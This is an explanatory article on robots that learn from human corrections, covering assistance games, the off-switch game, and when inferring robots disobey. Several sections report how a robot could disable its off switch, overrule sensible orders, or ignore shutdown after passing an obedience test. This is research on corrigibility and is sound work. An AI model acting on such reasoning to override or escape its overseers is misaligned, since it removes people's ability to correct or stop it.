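# Correcting robots so that they learn what people intend

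## Commands, intentions and corrections

In learning from correction, a robot changes its behaviour after a person corrects it. A correction is anything a person does to change the robot's behaviour, either during it or afterwards, such as pushing the robot's arm, taking over its controls, telling it what it did wrong or stopping it. The approach is relevant to alignment, the problem of getting machines to do what people intend, which can differ from what people literally ask for.

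A woman might ask a robot arm in her kitchen to bring her coffee. The arm lifts the cup, moves it in a straight line across the table and sets it down in front of her. Nothing spills, and the robot has done what she asked, but halfway across she reached out to push the arm aside because the cup was passing over her open laptop. This example is close to real experiments. *Sources of human feedback*, a set of lecture slides by the roboticist Bajcsy, lists three tasks from one user study: keeping a cup upright, staying close to the table and not going over a laptop.

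### What the command leaves out

The owner said nothing about the laptop, keeping the cup upright, slowing down near her face or avoiding the vase. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) write in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a designer has to specify what to do and also "the much larger space of what not to do". People forget the second part because their surroundings usually satisfy it already. The vases in the room are whole, so nobody thinks to mention them. AI researchers have long known a version of this as the frame problem, the need to state everything that should stay the same as well as what should change.

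A manufacturer would struggle to write down all the missing conditions at the factory, because they depend on what the robot is carrying and what is around it. "Never carry anything over a laptop" is too broad. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a cup of water must not pass above a laptop, but a dry sponge may. The cup needs rules about where it may go, how fast it may move near the laptop and how far it may tilt. An empty cup can safely go where a full one cannot. Other hazards come from how objects are arranged. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A robot that moves the lamp can drag the pitcher off the table without touching it.

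A home with 100 kinds of object has 9,900 possible pairings of one kind to carry and a different kind to carry it over, and there are more cases if the contents of a cup matter. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, say it is infeasible to list all such constraints.

Broader rules cover more cases, but the robot then has to work out when they apply. "Do not damage property" covers the laptop, but only for a robot that can already tell that coffee above a keyboard threatens property. General rules for robots go back to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. More recently, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generate written rule lists for robots and amend them automatically. They find that the amendments tend to make the rules more general.

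Language models can now work out many of the rules a robot should follow, so people no longer have to write the common-sense ones. Brunke and colleagues give a language model a description of the scene and the object in the robot's gripper. For a cup of water near a laptop, the model returns three rules: do not hold the cup above the laptop, move with caution, and do not rotate the cup freely. A safety filter then alters any movement command that would break these rules. The inferred rules can still be wrong. Tsai and colleagues discuss 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers such rules from camera images for a four-legged robot. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one.

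A deeper limit is that some of what the owner wants isn't common sense. She may like the cup carried low because a raised arm near her head makes her nervous. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, note that a designer may not know how users want a robot to treat their possessions. What people want also differs from user to user, and even from day to day. General knowledge doesn't include these preferences, so somebody has to tell the robot, and pushing its arm is one way to do that.

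### Wrong goal or poor skill

The robot might carry the cup over the laptop because its goal is wrong, meaning that it gives the laptop no weight when it chooses a route. Better motors would not fix that. Or the robot might have planned a route around the laptop but lacked the skill to follow it, so the arm drifted off course.

Sinha and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what a robot *should* do, according to the people affected, and what it *could* do. In one example that blurs this distinction, a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips but grips it so hard that it crushes them. They count this as misalignment because the movement violates what the person wanted. But the cause could be either a clumsy gripper or an objective that doesn't penalize crushing chips, and an onlooker can't tell which.

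Skill and judgement do come apart in practice. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. They built pairs of simulated tasks that need nearly the same motion but differ in what the motion does, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. Then they trained four VLAs further on the safe versions only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. On the pair that involves pouring and electronics, a VLA called π0 went from no successes early in training to 24% on the safe version and 18% on the hazardous one. The benchmark also records how far each attempt got, because a robot that drops the phone on its way to the stove would otherwise look prudent. (In these tests the instruction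 itself asked for the hazard, so the models were following orders.)

A correction may address a wrong goal or poor skill, and people rarely say which. When the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, she might mean "don't go there" or "you've slipped off your path". If the goal was wrong, the robot should change its route on every later trip, whether it is carrying coffee or tea, but if it only slipped, it should keep its goal and practise. A robot that confuses the two may take the correction of a slip as a sign that its owner dislikes short routes, or may respond to a real objection by following the same bad route more accurately.

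The push is also imprecise. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out that a person who moves the cup closer to the table may tilt it by accident. A robot that treats the whole push as intentional would take the tilt as evidence that the owner wants her cup tilted.

### How a robot represents the task

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. For example, given the positions of the cup and the laptop, the policy's output might be to move the gripper two centimetres left.

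One way to get a policy is from *demonstrations*, which are complete examples of the task performed by a person. The owner could guide the arm by hand from the counter to her seat, or drive it with a control device, which roboticists call teleoperation. *Behaviour cloning* then trains the policy to copy the recorded actions. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, gives a simple version of the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

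L(θ) = Σ ‖u − π_θ(x)‖²

Here x is a recorded situation, u is what the person did in it, π_θ(x) is what the policy would do, and θ is the network's adjustable weights. The sum runs over every recorded moment. The policy copies the detour around the laptop but not the reason for it, so it may not take a sensible detour when the laptop is moved to the other end of the table. Roboticists use the term "distribution shift" for the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use.

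VLAs do this kind of copying on a large scale. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains how it worked in RT-2, Google's 2023 model that gave the type its name. The model received a camera image and an instruction and produced a short string of numbers that set the gripper's next position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task. For training data, people teleoperated 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. A model like this has no separate entry for "distance from laptop" that an engineer could increase.

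A *reward function* does have such entries. It gives behaviour a score that represents what the person wants, and in much of the research on corrections this score is a weighted sum of *features*, measurable properties of the behaviour. Suppose the coffee robot uses two features, the length of the route in metres and the seconds the cup spends above the laptop. The straight route is 1 metre long with 1 second above the laptop, and the detour is 1.5 metres long with none. Each metre subtracts 1 point from the score.

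- If a second above the laptop costs nothing, the straight route scores −1 and the detour −1.5, so the robot goes straight.
- If it costs 3 points, the straight route scores −4 and the detour still −1.5, so the robot goes around.

The owner knows the right weight and the robot doesn't. Learning from her correction then means estimating that weight from what she does.

### The noisily rational person

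To get from a push to a weight, the robot needs some model of how people act. Treating them as perfect would be a mistake, since one careless nudge would then count as proof. Most work in this area instead assumes a *noisily rational* person, who usually picks better actions and whose mistakes become less likely the more they cost:

P(action) ∝ exp(value / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the amount of noise in the person's choices. When β is near 0, she almost always picks the best action, and as β grows, her choices become closer to random. This follows the convention in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Other papers, including the one by Bobu and colleagues, multiply by β instead of dividing by it, so in those papers a higher β means less noise.

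With two possible actions, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is how much better the action is than its alternative. Say the owner can push the arm onto the detour or leave it alone, and the effort of pushing subtracts half a point. If she cares about the laptop, the detour gains 2.5 points, so U = 2. If she doesn't, the detour loses half a point and the effort subtracts another half, so U = −1. With β = 1, she pushes with probability 0.88 if she cares and 0.27 if she doesn't.

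The robot can use these probabilities to infer whether she cares from what she does. If it starts at even odds and feels a push, it should raise its probability that she cares to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If she watches the cup go over the laptop and does nothing, the probability falls to about 14%, so her inaction is evidence too. For a noisier person, with β = 4, the same push raises the probability only to about 59%.

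*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this formula by assuming that a person's choices come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best result and are otherwise as random as possible. The formula therefore adds little beyond the assumption that people do fairly well. It is still an assumption, and the paper warns that a robot with a wrong model of the person can infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

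### What each kind of correction can convey

Jeon and colleagues model many kinds of human input, from a shove to a spoken instruction, as a noisily rational choice. This requires specifying what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's movement. Both vary a good deal with the form of the correction.

- A push carries a direction and a size at one instant. The alternatives are all the other pushes the owner could have given. She has moved one point of the route, and the robot must guess how she would like the rest of it to change.
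- In a takeover, which papers also call an intervention, the person drives the robot for a while and then hands back control. This gives the robot a whole run of actions, including how to get out of the trouble it was in, and the moment she stepped in suggests where things had started to go wrong. Her reasons stay hidden.
- Speech can name the feature directly. "Keep it away from the laptop" picks out in one sentence what several pushes might leave unclear, and pointing can do some of the same work: Losey describes people using language and markers to show a robot that the cup and the coffee maker are what matter. Literal readings are a hazard here. A robot that never moves obeys "do not go into the water" perfectly, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so.
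- A stop is a choice between two options, halting the robot or letting it continue. It conveys that freezing on the spot beats whatever was about to happen. It gives no hint of what the robot should do instead.

The kind of correction a person chooses is also evidence. An owner who hits the stop button when she could have nudged the robot's arm probably saw a problem that a nudge wouldn't fix.

### Disturbance or information

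For decades, engineers treated a push on a robot arm as a disturbance to its planned path. The arm could resist the force, or go slack and let the person move it. The most common method, impedance control, dates from the 1980s and makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. If the arm is carrying something over a laptop and its owner pushes it away, it gives way gently, then returns to the same path when she lets go, because her pushes don't change the plan, however many times she repeats them.

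This was a reasonable way to keep people safe when they touch a moving machine. It also suits accidental contact, because someone who bumps the arm with a hip isn't trying to correct the robot. Losey and colleagues argue that people often touch a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, and that a robot that ignores the push loses information about what they want.

The two views differ in one term of the mathematics, the probability of a push given what the owner wants. A robot that treats pushes as disturbances assumes that this probability is the same whatever she wants. In the worked example, the owner would then be equally likely to push whether or not she cared about the laptop, so a robot that started at even odds would stay there. Losey and colleagues replace that assumption with the noisily rational model. In their user studies on a real robot arm, people preferred the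 robot that learned. Their robot keeps the spring, so it still yields softly to a hand, but after a push it recalculates its path and the spring then pulls the cup around the laptop.

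## Why uncertainty about the goal gives a robot reason to accept correction

A robot arm that recalculates its path after a push does so because its engineers built it to. A more capable robot, one that plans for itself how to reach a goal, could have a reason to prevent the push. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without an instinct for self-preservation, a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because being switched off would prevent the next delivery.

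Russell and several colleagues propose leaving the robot unsure of its goal. The argument goes like this:

1. The goals people give to robots are incomplete or wrong.
2. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing from correction.
3. A robot that is unsure of its goal, and is trying to get the person what she wants, gains information from correction.
4. So the unsure robot has a reason of its own to let her correct it.

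Spoken commands leave out most conditions, and written objectives do little better. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an example from a textbook, in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

A robot that is certain about what its owner wants can't learn from correction, because updating can't raise a probability of zero. In the coffee example, one push raised the robot's probability that its owner cares about the laptop from 50% to 77%. If it had started at 0%, updating on the push would have multiplied 0 by 0.88 and left it at 0, and further pushes wouldn't have changed it.

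The argument depends mostly on the claim that a robot gains from correction when it is unsure what its owner wants. This is true only if the robot pursues the owner's reward rather than a score of its own, and if her corrections depend on what she wants.

### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot, who share one reward function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define this game and call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches someone act and works out which reward function would explain her actions. This has two flaws as a way to build a helpful robot. A robot that adopted its owner's reward function would notice that she wants coffee in the morning and start to want coffee itself. It would also assume that she acts as if nobody were learning from her, but she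 would teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare supplies than by making a cup of coffee efficiently.

The formal game has these parts:

- a set of world states s, such as the positions of the arm, the cup and the laptop
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a hidden parameter θ, such as the cost of a second above the laptop
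- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and θ
- starting probabilities over states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The person sees θ at the start and the robot doesn't. At each step, both see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The person teaches and the robot learns because doing so raises their shared reward, not because a rule requires it.

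An example from the paper shows that a person teaching a robot may do better by acting differently than she would alone. She makes two office supplies, either two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that she much prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

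The same thing happens in the paper's simulations, in which an algorithm played the person and steered a robot around a grid before leaving it to work alone. Demonstrations chosen to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the goal than demonstrations that collected the most reward. An owner who pushes the cup further from her laptop than she needs to may also be teaching, and a robot that assumes she moved it only as far as necessary will learn to keep the cup too far away.

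Whether a person can redirect a robot can depend on how the robot interprets her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) works through a block-building task that shows this. If the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape and assumes that she places blocks as though working alone, it will finish that shape whatever she does. If it instead reads her block as a message, it builds the right one.

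Solving an assistance game is hard because the robot's plans have to account for what it might learn later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to track only the present state and its current probabilities over θ, not the full history. This simplifies planning, but most later work still used toy worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts the house the player has in mind and her next action, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. In one episode, the assistant builds the walls too tall, the player breaks a single block, and the assistant works out the right height and breaks the other excess blocks. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5,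 compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert.

Minecraft has no motors or camera noise, so the experiment is very different from a robot working in a kitchen, but it exposed a problem the method will also face there. The assistant needs a model of the person to train with. Models that treated players as near-optimal reward maximizers, including one close to the noisily rational model, predicted real players badly and built houses much faster than they did. The best assistants came from training with a model that combined imitation of real players with planning.

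### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce this problem to one decision by a robot that is considering an action. The robot can take the action, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to tidy its owner's desk. The mess might be a filing system, so the robot thinks tidying is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which value is correct.

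- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she lets the good action through and stops the bad one.

The robot expects her to switch it off four times in ten, and it still does better by waiting. Waiting gains it 4 over acting, which is the expected harm she prevents. More generally, if she never errs, the gain from deferring is the smaller of two amounts: the expected good the robot would forgo by switching itself off (here 6) and the expected harm it would risk by acting (here 4). Neither can be negative, so deferring to her never lowers the expected payoff. This is the familiar result in decision theory that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average.

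The argument depends on her pressing the switch for a reason. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, whatever the action was worth, waiting would be worth 1, half the 2 the robot expects from acting, so the robot would do better to act. A robot that thinks its owner presses the switch regardless of the action's worth therefore has no reason to leave the switch alone.

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

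| Probability that the action is good | Worth of acting | Worth of deferring to a person who never errs | Gain from deferring | Error rate at which the gain reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the robot has no preference between waiting and acting, so any chance that she might stop a good action by mistake is enough to make it bypass her.

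### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She then lets a good action through with probability 1 − e and a bad one through with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring beats acting, which is worth 2, only while e is below 0.4. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that leans towards acting should defer as long as she is wrong less often than it would be. For a noisily rational person with β = 10, e is about 0.27 and deferring is worth about 3.3. Deferring loses its advantage over acting when β reaches about 25.

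Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

Their calculations for fallible people assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve and that the person is noisily rational. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions. Game theory deals with rational players, so they replace the person who errs with a rational player whose preferences are sometimes the exact opposite of the person's true ones. She and the robot want the same outcome except when her preferences are reversed, and then whatever the robot gains, she loses. Averaging over these cases shows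 that what the robot should do depends on only five numbers: how likely the action is to be good, its average value if good and if bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case.

Worth of deferring = P(good) × P(she is right, if good) × average value if good + P(bad) × P(she is wrong, if bad) × average value if bad

(The theorem as printed has an error in the last term, which is corrected in its proof.) The desk example uses one error rate, but the formula allows two. If the owner stops good actions at rate s and misses bad ones at rate m, deferring is worth 6 − 6s − 4m. With a nervous owner who stops half of all good actions but catches every bad one, deferring is worth 3, compared with 2 for acting. With an owner who is always on her phone and never stops anything, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. The two kinds of mistake reduce the value of deferring by different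 amounts, which a single figure for how rational someone is would not show.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a designer who tries to make a robot safe by making it as unsure as possible about its goal makes it less useful, because the robot can no longer tell which action to propose. In their simulations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and excess doubt reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

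The game also simplifies by assuming that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, that asking carries no penalty, and that the person knows everything the robot knows. The paper concedes that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the third assumption. In their example, a software assistant can see which operating system a piece of file-deletion code suits, but only the user knows which system she has. If the assistant always waits for her verdict, the expected payoff is at most 1. If it runs one kind of code without asking and waits only on the other, the expected payoff is 1.75, even though she reasons perfectly from what she knows.

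### One reward function behind every kind of feedback

The off switch is only one of the signals an owner can send. Jeon and colleagues, who treat all of them as noisily rational choices, call the method reward-rational choice. Write C for the set of things she could have done and ψ, the "grounding", for the function that turns each of them into robot behaviour that a reward function r can score. The probability that she picks option c is then

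P(c | r, C) = exp(r(ψ(c)) / β) / Σ exp(r(ψ(c′)) / β),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

How the robot interprets feedback depends mostly on the grounding, ψ, which matches each piece of feedback to one or more paths. For a push, ψ bends the whole planned path smoothly through the point where the person moved the arm, keeping both ends fixed. For a stop, it gives the path so far, followed by standing still for the rest of the time. For an instruction, it gives all the paths that fit the words, each equally likely. For scolding, it gives whatever the person had expected the robot to do, because people tend to reward and punish relative to their expectations and not on an absolute scale.

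Once every signal is treated as a choice about the same r, the robot can combine signals by multiplying their probabilities. After one push, the coffee robot is 77% sure that its owner cares about the laptop. On a later trip it heads for the laptop again, and she hits the stop button. Suppose that stopping the robot means she loses the coffee, worth 2 points, but avoids a 3-point loss if she cares about the laptop. With β = 1, she stops the robot with probability 0.73 if she cares and 0.12 if she doesn't. The stop alone would take the robot from even odds to 86%, and the push and the stop together take it to 95%. The stop is stronger evidence than the push here because an owner who didn't care about the laptop would lose more by stopping the robot than by pushing it.

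Multiplying like this assumes that the signals are independent once r is fixed. If the owner mistook a placemat for her laptop on both trips, the robot has counted one mistake twice. It also assumes that she acts on the same r throughout, so if she has since bought a waterproof keyboard, the robot will still count her old push as evidence against the new route.

A robot can use the same mathematics to choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulated tests by Jeon and colleagues, full demonstrations were the most informative early on, when the robot had learned little. Later, asking the person to choose between two behaviours was better for fine-tuning.

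### Instructions and descriptions

If every signal is evidence about the reward, people might do best to describe what matters to them instead of giving commands. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) tests when this is true. It is the closest thing to a direct comparison of commands with richer feedback, although its task is about mushrooms and does not involve a robot.

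There are nine kinds of mushroom, made from three colours and three textures, and each colour and texture adds or subtracts up to 2 points. A guide who knows these values advises a tourist standing at a patch with three kinds on offer. The guide can give an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted green mushroom", which the tourist follows if that mushroom is there and otherwise ignores, picking at random. Or the guide can give a *description*, such as "spotted is worth +1", which the tourist can use anywhere. The tourist visits H patches in total, and the guide sees only the first. The value of a piece of advice is

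(1/H) × reward at this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward at future patches.

H stands for how much the listener will have to do unsupervised. In simulations with an almost ideal guide, instructions worked better than descriptions at H = 1, where they produced the highest possible average reward, but descriptions outperformed them as H grew. Instructions did better relative to descriptions when a patch held more kinds of mushroom, because a guide can always name the best kind, while a single feature may not identify it.

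Then 99 people played the guide. Each chose one piece of advice from a menu for each of 28 tourists, with H set to 1, 2 or 4. They behaved much as the theory predicts, favouring instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when the tourist had more.

Earnings also depended on how the listener interpreted the advice. A literal listener obeys instructions and accepts descriptions as stated. An inferring listener works out what values would have led the guide to give that advice. Averaged over all possible patches, the literal listener earned 0.79 per choice and the best inferring listener earned 0.94. The best inferring listener didn't know how many patches the guide had in mind, but guessed it partly from the form of the advice, since an instruction suggests that the guide is thinking only about the present patch.

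Nearly all of the improvement came from instructions. Treating instructions as evidence about the reward raised later earnings by 0.42 on average, while treating descriptions the same way lowered them by 0.07. The model was built on the assumption that guides would exaggerate, for instance by calling a +1 feature +2 to steer the tourist more firmly, but people mostly told the truth. When someone states plainly what matters to her, a robot may do better to simply believe her. But an instruction like "Move left" is of little use later unless the robot infers that the laptop was the reason for it.

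A real kitchen is more complicated than this setup. The guides spoke only once, choosing from a fixed list of messages, to a listener that already knew what every word meant, and each choice took a single step. Later experiments have mostly compared other things. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023), neural networks taught one another. Demonstrations worked better on the simplest tasks, but language worked better on harder ones because it generalized better to unseen cases. In another simulation, reported in *Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language* (2023), learners did better with both demonstrations and instructions, in either order, than with either alone.

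*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) compares a robot that chooses its own questions with a person who chooses what to teach. Both methods use pairs of behaviours, one better than the other. A robot that doesn't know the answer can expect to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities with each question, while a teacher who knows the goal can pick a pair that rules out three-quarters. In simulation, a teacher who also knew exactly what the robot had learned so far needed about half as many rounds.

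That advantage faded when four teachers took turns, because each wasted rounds on things the others had already taught. In a household, one person might show the robot where a mug goes, and another might teach it the same thing days later. Mirenzi and Admoni had the robot report what it had learned, choosing the report that would best correct the teacher's beliefs about what it knew. In a study in which 101 people alternated with a simulated co-teacher, the robot's final estimate of the goal was more accurate with these reports than with no reports or a plain summary of its beliefs. In the rounds the human participants taught, though, the tailored reports did no better than the plain summary.

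## When a robot that infers intentions resists correction

A robot that treats its owner's corrections as evidence about what she wants can conclude that one of them was a mistake. In the off-switch game, a robot has reason to defer to a person who errs less often than it would. As it learns more about her, though, it may expect to err less often than she does, which gives it reason to overrule her. This benefits her if its model of her is right, but if the model is wrong, the robot ignores good orders.

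### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person supervising a robot. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. As in an assistance game, they share a reward that only she knows, and she is noisily rational. The reward here is a weighted sum of features. Nothing the robot does at one step affects the next, which keeps the mathematics simple.

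The model uses two measures:

- Obedience is the probability that the robot does what she ordered.
- The autonomy advantage is the average reward from what the robot does, minus the average reward from what she ordered.

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0. An ideal inferring robot updates its probabilities over the weights using all her orders so far, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Milli and colleagues prove that its advantage is never negative. The ordered action is always one of its options, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better, and if its model of her is correct, those expectations are right on average. If she never errs, each order is the best action under every set of weights the robot still considers possible, so it always obeys. If she sometimes errs, it can earn more than a blindly obedient robot,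 but only by disobeying, because both earn the same reward when they follow an order.

In the coffee robot example, the straight route scores −4 if the robot's owner cares about the laptop and −1 if she doesn't, and the detour scores −1.5 either way. Suppose she orders the straight route. With β = 1, the probability that she gives this order is 0.08 if she cares and 0.62 if she doesn't.

- A robot that starts at even odds lowers its probability that she cares to 11%. The straight route is then worth about −1.3 on average, so the robot obeys.
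- A robot that is already 95% sure she cares, after an earlier push and stop, lowers its probability only to about 70%. The straight route is then worth about −3.1, so the robot takes the detour.

If she was distracted, the second robot has protected her laptop. But if she has since put the laptop away and the robot hasn't noticed, it has overruled a sensible order. She would have to give the order three times before it obeyed.

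Simulations by Milli and colleagues, with ten possible actions and ten features, show the same pattern. The robot's obedience falls as it learns, until it follows only orders that are actually best. The worse the person is at giving orders, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling her. It also takes longer to reach that gain, because bad orders are poor evidence about what she wants.

### Why one kind of robot obeys the first order

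The ideal robot needs a lot of computation in complex settings, so Milli and colleagues also study one that needs less, the maximum-likelihood robot. It starts with no belief about what the person wants. It picks the single set of weights that would make her orders so far most probable, and acts as if those weights were correct.

The maximum-likelihood robot nearly always follows the first order it receives. It chooses the weights that make the order most probable, and with only one order to explain, those are weights under which that order was the best thing to ask for. (Larger weights always make the order more probable, so the designer has to cap their size.) If any inferring robot would follow a given first order, the maximum-likelihood robot follows it too. An ideal robot with strong prior beliefs may refuse.

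The exception is an order that isn't best under any weights. Suppose a robot carrying a cup scores its paths by one feature, the cup's height in centimetres. The highest path is best if the weight on height is positive, and the lowest is best if it is negative. No weight makes a medium height best, so an owner who asks for "medium" will never get it.

The maximum-likelihood robot is also less affected by a wrong estimate of β, the parameter that describes how careless the person is. Misjudging β multiplies all the robot's estimated weights by the same number, which leaves its ranking of actions unchanged. The ideal robot balances the person's orders against its prior beliefs, so a wrong β can change what it does. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the approximation to the supposedly optimal method, at least while robots' models of people are poor.

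### Missing and extra features

The proof that inferring intentions works better than obeying orders assumes that the robot has the right features. Milli and colleagues removed some features and added others in the simulations.

A robot whose list of features was incomplete obeyed less than it should have. Its autonomy advantage could turn negative, in which case its owner would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. When the list included irrelevant features as well as the correct ones, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct list alone. It still did better than a blindly obedient robot, and in the long run it reached the greatest possible advantage.

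The difference arises because a robot uses features to make sense of orders. Suppose a robot considers only the length of a route and always prefers shorter ones. When its owner orders the detour, the robot can't explain the order by changing how much length matters, so it treats the order as a mistake and goes straight over the laptop. If the robot also has a feature for time spent above the laptop, it can make sense of the order. A further feature for distance from the fruit bowl gives it one more possible explanation, which later orders can rule out. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

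They also propose a way for a robot to notice that it lacks some:

1. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order.
2. After each order, it works out what weights it would infer from that order alone, and whether it would then have chosen the ordered action.
3. At the end, it counts how often the answer was yes.
4. If the share is close to 1, it starts acting on its own inferences. If not, it goes on obeying.

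The test works because a maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should agree with almost every individual order. If it can reproduce only seven orders out of ten, its features probably can't express what the person cares about. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot using the test did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing. Other methods are needed to identify the missing feature.

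Testing how well a robot predicts a person's orders can also miss other kinds of errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose software treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. When it then starts acting on its own, it does the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, passing the test allows the robot to ignore shutdown orders permanently.

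Carey's main example involves a sign error. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programming mistake turns the large penalty into a bonus, so the robot values the risky option at either 2 or 54. It takes the risky option whatever she advises, and it ignores an order to shut down partway through because it expects more from carrying on. Its uncertainty about her preferences doesn't make it stop, because both of the values it considers possible are higher than the value of shutting down. One game in twenty ends at −50, which makes the average result negative whatever strategy she adopts.

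If engineers hard-code the robot to shut down on request, the human can get an average reward of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can plan a route on which the shutdown button doesn't work, it will take that route. If engineers instead reward the robot for shutting down, a large enough reward makes healthy robots shut down too. Carey argues for a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for engineers to verify, works even when the reward function is wrong, and gives the robot no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't build one.

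### A ceiling on what one action can teach

A robot can misread a person because it has the wrong idea of why she acts, even when it has the right features and she never errs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with their block-building task, in which a person and a robot take turns and only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. The two have already stacked two blocks, and each has one more to place. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

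Suppose she wants the low shape, and the robot gives that a probability of 0.25. She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as though she were building alone. Someone building the low shape alone would certainly put the next block at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone could place the last two blocks in either order, so she would put the next one at the side half the time. The robot's new probability for the low shape is

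(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and finishes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block, which also finishes the tall shape.

If the robot starts with probability b, her move can raise its belief to at most 2b / (1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. This calculation already assumes that she plays perfectly, so she can't raise the limit by being more careful. The limit exists because the side block is a correct move for both shapes. More generally, if k actions are equally good for the true goal, and those k are among m actions that are equally good for its rival, one action can multiply the odds of the true goal by at most m/k. The robot therefore learns nothing when the two goals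 have exactly the same good actions.

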